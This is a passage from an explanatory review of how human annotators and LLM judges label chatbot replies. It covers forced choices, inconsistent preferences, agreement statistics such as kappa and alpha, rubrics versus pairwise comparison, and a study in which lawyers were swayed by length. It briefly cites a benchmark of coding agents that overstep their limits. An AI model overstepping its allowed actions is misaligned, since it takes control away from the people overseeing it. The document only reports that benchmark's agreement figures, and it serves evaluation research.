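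An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how a forced choice comes about. An annotator starts with a stable response set, the options they would endorse whenever they judged the item carefully. Lapses of attention may add or remove an option. If more than one is left, the annotator has to pick, and the record shows only the pick. In symbols, for one item:

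O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of annotators who hold each stable response set, E describes the lapses, F describes how people pick one option from a set, and O is the share who choose each option. Evaluators see only O, and infinitely many values of θ can produce the same O unless the form has an option for every possible response set.

Take an invented joke that 100 people judge without lapses. Twenty find only "toxic" reasonable, 40 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 would accept either. When they have to choose, a quarter of those 40 say "toxic", so the forced-choice result is 30% toxic. An evaluator wants to replace these people with one of two LLM judges, and asks each judge about the joke many times:

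| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Says "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge 2 matches the people's forced choices perfectly, so an evaluator who relies on those choices would select Judge 2. But if a company removes every joke that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, the people and Judge 1 would remove this joke and Judge 2 would keep it. Judge 1 rates the joke as the people do, and differs only in which answer it picks when forced to choose one.

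Real LLM judges do break ties differently. On a task about the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also accept the positive one. The answer ran from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. On the same task, the judge that looked best by one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge. In the latest results, which cover 11 tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that standard forced-choice validation selects judges that perform as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. (The first version had 34%, from a single toxicity dataset and five models.)

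The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on a simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions, based on the LLM judges, about how many annotators would also have accepted another answer. On some tasks both methods picked the same judge. Comparing the full distribution of forced choices works nearly as well if few people see more than one reasonable answer, but the losses grow once this becomes common. Finding out how common it is would require having people fill in both forms.

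The fixes take little effort, which is a good reason to make them without waiting for certainty. Evaluators can add a clearly defined "maybe" option, or have annotators complete both forms for a small sample. In the simulation, a sample of 100 was enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Does the annotator have a preference at all?

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators have some opinion of the replies, even if the format distorts it. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

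Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer given without any preference. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot and might form differently another day. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading. A genuine preference reflects something the annotator values, though it may not be fully settled.

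To tell them apart, they propose checking whether annotators give the same answer when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options in a different order. Another check compares answers to different items that involve the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly stay the same across these checks. But an annotator can pass every check and still be answering the wrong question. One person may consistently read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive. Detecting this requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria.

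Ghafouri and colleagues tested some of this on two public datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, annotators had scored conversations with language models. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by a single annotator, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (about 20%). The format didn't change, so this gives some idea of the background noise that the experiment with the graduate students didn't measure, though on a different scale.

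Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same but the scores were at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by type:

| Type | Cases | Example | One annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there!" and an offer of help, in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
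| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The greeting is a good example of a number that reflects no real preference. But Ghafouri and colleagues had already selected cases with large differences, so the 57% in the table is not the share of all human feedback that consists of non-attitudes. They also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, which is nearly true by definition, since they use the content to decide whether there was anything to have a preference about.

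Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and split the annotators by how inconsistent they were. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not simply average out. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Developers would find inconsistency hard to screen for in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

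It is less clear that the filtered labels are better. A person who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so the filter may keep some people because they are severe and remove others because they use the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on the result. Still, the 18.6% shows that choosing which annotators to trust can decide many safety labels, and few users of a dataset would ever see that choice.

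They also concede that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and that annotators probably have stable preferences about those. Even a constructed preference can be worth training on. Someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for A, which Bradley-Terry can represent. This becomes a problem when the other 25% depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt.

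### Wording and order

PluriHarms provides limited evidence of how much wording matters. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared the scores each annotator gave to the two versions. About 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output through its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

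The pair is arguably not perfectly equivalent, because the second request sounds more like engineering and the first more like sabotage, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 100-point difference. Three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate reliably, though a small follow-up survey with smaller wording changes also found that about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores.

The effect of reply order is easier to check, and the little evidence available for people is reassuring. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, probably because the first replies were better rather than because they came first. When the students rated the replies separately, they also gave more 5s to those from the first position (23% against 16%).

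GPT-3.5 did much worse. Bansal and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and told it to name one reply. They recorded a tie whenever it changed its answer, which produced ties on 47.1% of pairs. The model's output was nearly repeatable at the setting they used, so the order probably caused the changes. GPT-3.5 is old, but the problem isn't confined to it. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* also describes effects of position and prompt wording, and Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* reports that LLM judges give inconsistent scores across repeated runs. Evaluators who use an LLM judge to avoid the quirks of human annotators may therefore introduce different ones.

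The effect of the instructions is harder to assess. Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined so that annotators could interpret it themselves. A student could therefore have taken it to mean safety on one form and usefulness on the other, and answered sincerely both times. Stricter instructions might have brought the formats' results closer together, but the experiment didn't test them.

### How much of a label belongs to the output?

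When one reply is clearly better, the label depends mostly on the replies, not the format. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with consistent verdicts had larger gaps between their ratings than pairs with inconsistent ones. Among the graduate students, who are the best test of a change in format alone, only 12% of verdicts reversed, and some of those might have reversed even if the students had used the same form twice.

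In Bansal and colleagues' human data, however, equal ratings were almost no help in predicting whether other people would call two replies equal side by side. Pairs that tied on ratings also tied in the comparisons 33% of the time, compared with 31% for all pairs. A verdict of "equal" seems to depend mostly on how the question is asked. The same seems true of harm labels close to the cutoff, where a rewording or a different choice of annotators can change the result. Such verdicts are weak evidence of fixed human values, and a developer who trains on them should at least check whether the same people would give the same answer again.

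## How much agreement does structure produce, and does agreement show that a judgment is right?

Developers usually check labels by having two or more annotators judge the same items and counting how often they agree. They use fixed formats partly to increase agreement, and there is good evidence that these formats do so and often make judgments more accurate. But annotators can also agree on something wrong or irrelevant.

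### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for safety. They both call 90 of them safe. Each also flags 5 answers as unsafe, but never the same ones:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: unsafe | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, but on none of the unsafe ones. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

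kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Each annotator here calls 95% of answers safe. If they did so at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, both saying "safe" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and both saying "unsafe" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). They actually agree 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

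Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two examiners checked dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every eye. When the researchers kept the same seven disagreements but changed the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77.

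Papers on AI often cite this effect to explain low kappas. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, an LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the negative values mostly to how rare those violations were. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for the same reason.

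That is a sensible precaution, but a rare label can still have a high kappa. The examiners also passed about 90% of the right eyes, and kappa for those was 0.91. Both examiners failed six of the seven right eyes that either of them failed, compared with one of eight left eyes. So a low kappa on a rare label may well mean that annotators can't agree about the cases the developer hired them to find.

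One popular adjustment for skewed labels doubles the raw agreement and subtracts 1. It gives the two safety annotators a fairly high score of 0.8, even though they never flagged the same answer as unsafe. Calculating agreement separately for each label is more useful. Agreement on "unsafe" is twice the number of answers that both annotators flagged, divided by the total number of flags they made. That gives 0% for "unsafe", and the same calculation gives 95% for "safe".

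Kappa compares two annotators who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items, and researchers can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier chose it for this flexibility, and also used it to measure how well an LLM judge agrees with itself, treating each run as a separate annotator. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

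The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from differences between the items rather than from the annotators or noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a consistency version, which ignores constant differences in strictness between annotators, from an absolute agreement version, which counts them.

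If one annotator rates three replies 5, 6 and 7 and a stricter one rates them 3, 4 and 5, the intraclass correlation is 1 in its consistency version and 0.33 in its absolute agreement version, while Krippendorff's alpha (using squared differences) is 0. All three values are correct. A developer who only wants to rank the replies can rely on the consistency version, but one who discards every reply rated below 5 would keep all three using the first annotator's scores and only one using the stricter annotator's.

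Many developers still report only raw agreement for LLM judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench, a popular set of comparisons, corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the two replies won equally often and there were no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, but the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the drop may come from the judges' trouble with ties.

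### Why an unreliable score can't be very valid

The strongest theoretical argument for structure is a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, and that *A standard for test reliability in group research* restates:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the target)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. If a score measures exactly the right quality, and the target it is compared with is measured without error, the observed correlation between them is the square root of the score's reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.25 therefore can't have a correlation above 0.5 with its target, and one with a reliability of 0.64 can't exceed 0.8.

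Adding structure or averaging more annotators can raise the limit. If the annotators' errors are independent, the average of four annotators who each have a reliability of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.57, which raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.76. However, using four annotators costs four times as much as using one.

How much reliability a developer needs depends on the decision. *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that the usual minimum of 0.7 or 0.8 isn't justified for comparing groups, because a larger sample can make up for the noise. That argument applies to comparing two models' average scores over thousands of prompts, but not to deciding whether one particular reply is safe.

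### Evidence from outside AI

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades or whether prisoners on parole would offend again. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the information as a whole, while in mechanical prediction, a formula combines it in the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies, and the formula did as well as the experts or better in almost all of them. William Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in 2000 with 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were in 6% to 16%.

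*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Although the formulas never had information the experts lacked, they predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts who combined the information in their heads.

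Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to inconsistency. If an applicant scores 80 on a test and 60 in an interview, a recruiter who weights the test at 70% and the interview at 30% arrives at 74. If the same recruiter reverses those weights the next day, an identical applicant gets 66. Varying the weights would help if it reflected real insight into particular applicants, but research mostly finds that it doesn't. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgments even tends to predict outcomes better than the expert does.

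Work by Kuncel and colleagues suggests an advantage of rubrics. They report that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. With a rubric, the annotator notes whether a reply mentions an ambulance, and a formula adds up the points. Kuncel and colleagues also report that the choice of formula matters less than having one, so a rubric's author may not need to get the points exactly right.

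There are two reasons for caution. First, doctors seem to do better against formulas than recruiters do. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic formulas were rarely superior to doctors' judgment, and that missing fewer cases generally meant more false alarms. Second, a recruiter's formula can be checked against how people later perform at work. Chatbot replies seldom have a later outcome to check against, so a bad set of criteria can go unnoticed for longer.

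Structure has a similar advantage in job interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated how well hiring methods predict job performance, and put the correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Traditional interviews for medical school have a reliability of about 0.42, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.65. If job interviews are similar, unstructured ones fall far short of that limit, so they must also be measuring the wrong things. Structured interviews may do better partly because someone has to think about what the job requires before writing the questions.

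The evidence on marking rubrics is more mixed. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of them in 2007. In most studies that reported exact agreement, two markers gave the same score 55% to 75% of the time, although they were usually within one point of each other. Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they score each quality separately, are specific to the task, and come with sample answers or training. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes marks more valid.

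### What translation researchers learned

Machine translation is the best-studied AI annotation task, largely because of an annual competition called WMT. Around 2020, WMT's human evaluation relied heavily on crowd workers who gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues published a study in which professional translators re-evaluated the top 2020 systems for English to German and Chinese to English.

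The professionals marked every error in the text and labeled it by type and severity. Their scores were the sum of the penalties, mainly 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The resulting ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking. Unlike the crowd workers, the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowd workers did.

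The annotators changed along with the form, so error marking may not explain all of this improvement. Freitag and colleagues also had both the professionals and the crowd workers give overall scores from 0 to 6. On this simpler form, the professionals' results were much closer to the error-marking results than the crowd workers' were. Expertise therefore seems to account for a good deal of the improvement.

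WMT has since settled on a compromise called error span annotation, which it used for most language pairs in 2025. Annotators mark errors as minor or major without naming the type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that it was faster and cheaper than full error marking at about the same quality. Annotators have to look for errors, but they choose the score themselves, whereas the research on hiring would favor calculating it with a formula. The method may work because annotators are less likely to forget an error they have just marked, but can still judge that a single mistranslated word ruins the passage.

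### Can raters agree and still be wrong?

In the toast example, ten annotators agreed perfectly on a rubric score that wasn't valid. A criterion such as "the reply is over 200 words" is a simpler case. Anyone can count words, so the criterion's reliability is 1. Spearman's formula would therefore allow a perfect correlation with quality, but the actual correlation may be close to zero.

Norman and colleagues found two LLM judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 for consistency when they judged the same pairs again. Both also favored replies because of their position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so neither position should have won more than half the time, but Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. A developer who checked only for consistency would have rated both judges highly.

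With good written criteria, LLM judges can agree with experts too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a mean kappa of 0.76 across ten studies that compared them with health experts. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges applied seven criteria to replies to users with signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Their kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. Neither paper's figures show how much of the agreement came from the criteria. Psychiatrists have agreed poorly on mental health replies even with a shared rubric.

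But agreement among the judges themselves is much weaker evidence. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

| | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
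| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other exactly as well as people did, with a correlation of about 0.36 within each group. Spearman's formula implies that a judge and a person should also have correlated at about 0.36 if both groups were rating the same thing. The actual correlation was only 0.21, which implies that what the judges were measuring in common correlated at about 0.58 with what people were measuring in common. The same calculation gives 0.83 for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check.

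Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that LLM judges share errors because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. If so, averaging more judges wouldn't help, because shared errors don't cancel out. In their data, the panels' combined judgments moved toward the LLM consensus rather than the human one.

The human figures are also low. A correlation of 0.36 between two people means each person's scores are a noisy measure of what people in general think, though the calculation above allows for that noise.

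### Do clearer criteria help?

When judges disagree about a criterion, an obvious remedy is to rewrite it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this remedy without consulting human labels during the rewriting. They used five LLM judges, three of them Claude models, and three datasets that already had human judgments: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot dialogues (USR).

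Han and Kim first split each rubric into small clauses and had the judges apply them to a practice set. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses that caused the most disagreement. They gave the model the items that had divided the judges, along with the judges' reasons. Where possible, each new clause came with examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

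On the news summaries, the rewritten rubric raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. The control rubric had an alpha of 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote, not on rewriting alone.

But the judges' agreement with experts didn't detectably change. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two sets of scores put items in the same order. Tau went from 0.501 to 0.494, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.037 to 0.021. That range includes a small gain and a slightly larger loss, but a gain as large as the one in alpha looks unlikely.

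On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. Alpha fell by 0.012 on the medical conversations and rose by 0.027 on the dialogues. The medical test was weak because the model rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the items.

On all three datasets, the control rubrics also matched human judgments slightly better than the targeted rubrics did. None of these differences was statistically clear, so they don't show that resolving disagreements does harm. But they also don't support maximizing agreement among judges as a way to improve a rubric.

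In an invented example, a clause asks whether a summary "covers the main points". Some judges fail summaries that add trivial details, while others ignore the extras. Rewriting the clause as "covers the main points and nothing else" would end the disagreement. But if the experts never minded extra details, the judges who ignored them have moved from the right reading to the wrong one. The model that rewrites the clause cannot detect this, because it is given only the judges' reasons.

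Other disagreements are mistakes. Han and Kim describe a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply contained follow-up questions and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. Clearer wording would help, because the judge assessed the reply correctly and only got the double negative backwards.

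In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured how rubric changes affect agreement between LLM judges and people. They edited rubrics for grading student essays and for rating how well language models follow instructions, then gave the new versions to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The human scores came from existing datasets, so the people had used the original rubrics.

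Adding sample essays and background to the essay rubrics, and asking about each quality in a separate request, brought GPT-4o closer to the human markers on every quality they scored. One of the largest gains was for word choice, where Kendall's tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. For Llama, the separate requests seemed to matter more, and also adding the samples sometimes lowered agreement.

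For instruction following, GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by tau, was 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about a reply at once and 0.464 when it answered each in a separate request. Huynh and colleagues noticed that the judges leaned heavily toward "yes" when they answered everything together, perhaps because an early impression of the reply influenced later answers.

Splitting a judgment into criteria did not always help, though. For instruction following, GPT-4o agreed with people more when it gave a single overall score (0.536) than when it answered separate questions (0.464), possibly because the combined score was the share of "yes" answers, which treats every instruction as equally important. For essays, separate criteria helped most where the original rubric was complicated. Agreement also tended to fall when the researchers counted one essay as better than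 another only if it was at least as good on every criterion.

The two experiments used examples from different sources, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The sample essays that Huynh and colleagues added came with human scores, which showed the judge how people had interpreted the rubric. Han and Kim's examples came from the judges' own unanimous verdicts, so they could only reinforce the judges' existing judgments. But the human scorers in Huynh and colleagues' data never saw the edited rubrics. Their results therefore show that the judges got better at predicting existing human scores, not that the edits would make people's own judgments more accurate.

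### When does structure remove noise?

Spearman's formula shows what a developer gains and loses. A rubric usually raises reliability, but if it leaves out something important, it also lowers the true correlation with quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overall verdict has a true correlation of 0.9 with what the developer wants but a reliability of only 0.36. A rubric has a reliability of 0.81, but it misses some of what matters, so its true correlation is 0.7. If the annotators' random errors are independent and the target has no measurement error, the observed correlations are:

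| | One annotator | Average of four annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Rubric | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Despite its gap, the rubric is better with one annotator per reply, but the overall verdict is better with four. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't restore a quality that the rubric never measured. The case for structure is therefore strongest when a developer can collect only one or two judgments per item, or when an annotator's exceptions to the rules are mostly inconsistency, as they seem to be in hiring.

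When raters disagree because they read a criterion differently, a rewrite that picks one reading without finding out which is right only makes them converge. Agreement rises just as much when structure improves their judgments, so a developer can't tell from agreement alone which has happened. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. The developer should then test the new rubric against expert judgments that nobody used in writing it.

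## Do written criteria or direct comparisons follow expert judgment more closely?

A rubric's author has to say what makes an answer good before seeing the answer. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that skilled people can't always put what they know into words. A cyclist stays upright without being able to state the rule for steering, and he saw something similar in wine tasters and in doctors making a diagnosis. Researchers call this tacit knowledge.

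Annotators can use tacit knowledge when they compare two answers, but if they follow a rubric strictly, they can use only what its author managed to write down. This difference is much of the argument for comparisons.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, applied the idea to university marking. He considered open tasks such as essays and designs, where very different works can be equally good, and argued that preset criteria and a formula can't always give such work the right grade, however carefully the marker applies them.

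Sadler's first point is that any rubric is a sample of the possible criteria, so some works will have an important quality that it leaves out. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have gone on. If a rubric covers structure, evidence, clarity and referencing, and a student shows that the essay question rests on a false assumption, the marker has a good reason to raise the grade but nowhere to record it. Raising it anyway would break the promise to students that only the listed criteria count.

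A longer list would help with that essay, but Sadler thinks some qualities are hard to list. In a new field, people may not have words for them yet, and some may be impossible to put into words. Even familiar criteria can overlap in use. A marker who has already scored "structure" and "clarity" may have little left to assess under "coherence".

The formula also lets strengths make up for weaknesses by adding up points, as in the earlier stroke example, but an expert may instead require a minimum on every criterion or let one outstanding quality decide. Criteria also interact. For example, a confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one worse. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, so setting points for every combination is impractical.

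Sadler suggests testing any set of criteria by looking for a work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and for one that is strong on every criterion but not good. If either exists, the criteria are incomplete. Developers could easily run the same test on a rubric for chatbot replies.

He exempts some technical work. If people judge a solution only by whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases, those three criteria may fully describe its quality.

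Gupta and colleagues prove that any fixed list of criteria misses some conceivable quality. Sadler gives reasons to expect that real lists miss qualities people care about, but his evidence comes largely from conversations with academics, and he doesn't say how often this happens. In hiring, experts' departures from a formula turned out to be mostly inconsistency. Sadler objects that grading has no later outcome against which to test a formula, which is also true of most chatbot replies. Without such an outcome, though, nobody can check whether a marker's tacit sense of quality is right either. He concedes that fatigue, prejudice and the order in which markers read the work distort overall grades.

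### Halo effects

Some markers decide the grade first and then fit the rubric scores to it. Sadler cites a 1963 book on writing research that describes beginners choosing a total from their general impression, then dividing the points among the criteria to match it. He reports that experienced markers also commonly adjust the separate scores when the total looks wrong to them.

These are strong forms of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores on individual criteria. For example, a rater might mark a charming reply as accurate without checking it. High correlations between scores on different criteria don't prove a halo effect, because people who write clearly often also organize their work well.

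Even with a halo effect, the total may be more valid than one built up from the criteria if the marker's general impression is sound. But the scores for individual criteria are then misleading, because a reader can't tell whether weak evidence lowered the grade or a poor general impression lowered the score for evidence. Sadler notes that markers often agree on a grade while disagreeing substantially about the criteria. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants a rubric to show what to fix.

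### Comparative judgment in education

In comparative judgment, teachers see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns their choices into a scale. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, presents this as close to how people judged work before marking, which is little more than two centuries old and spread as the number of graduates grew. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* points out that the method also removes differences in severity between teachers.

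The reported reliability of direct comparisons can be very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and obtained a reliability of 0.97. They used an adaptive version of the method, which mostly pairs essays of similar estimated quality, on the reasoning that comparing a very good essay with a very bad one provides little information.

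Critics doubt figures like this because of how researchers usually calculate them:

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of the estimated scores

If the scores have a variance of 2 and an average squared error of 0.4, the reliability is 0.8. Stretching the scores to a variance of 4 without changing the error raises the reliability to 0.9. In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability.

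For example, if judges toss coins, half the essays win their first comparison. Adaptive pairing then matches winners with winners, so an essay that wins again seems to have beaten a strong opponent, and its score rises further. It seldom meets the early losers, although those comparisons could show that it is no better than they are. The scores spread out, and the formula counts much of the spread as real differences in quality.

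Another measure, split-halves reliability, divides the judges into two groups and checks whether the two groups' scales agree. Although both measures are widely used, according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, neither shows that the judges are right.

Comparative judgment also requires many comparisons. Across 49 assessments, a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Each comparison counts toward two essays, so 564 essays would need roughly 2,800 to 3,900 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 7,300 to 10,400 to reach 0.90.

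### A test with practicing lawyers

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise comparisons on 30 legal tasks, such as rewriting a contract clause in a client's favor or outlining a reply brief. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, a legal AI company. The annotators were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience, including 11 from two large American firms.

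Comparing two methods of judging quality requires an independent standard for which answer is better. To create one, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Each prompt asked for the same level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 answers per level for each task.

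For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in which the intended answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
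| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons did better than rubric scores on both measures, but the margins differed greatly, mainly because the first measure pools many lawyers' judgments and the second takes them one at a time. Each pair of levels received an average of 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of favoring the intended answer, a majority of 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, the majority will favor it only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. The pooled comparisons put 83% to 97% of the tasks in the intended order, depending on the pair of levels, while the average rubric scores did so for 53% to 60%.

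With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbors lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, and random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is close to guessing. An individual lawyer comparing two answers was right 66.9% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but much less reliable than the 0.908 correlation might suggest.

### Did the lawyers recognize quality or length?

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so someone with no legal knowledge could have matched the intended order almost every time by choosing the longer answer.

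Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more judgments. They kept the "excellent" answers and had Claude rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. The excellent answers won 70.3% of comparisons with the weaker ones before the rewrite and 43.7% after it.

To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assumed that length had helped the excellent answers before as much as it hurt them afterward:

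70.3% = 50% + other qualities + length

43.7% = 50% + other qualities − length

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. If the answers had been equally long, the excellent ones would have won 57.0% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, though the figures cover different sets of answers and nobody corrected the rubric scores for length.

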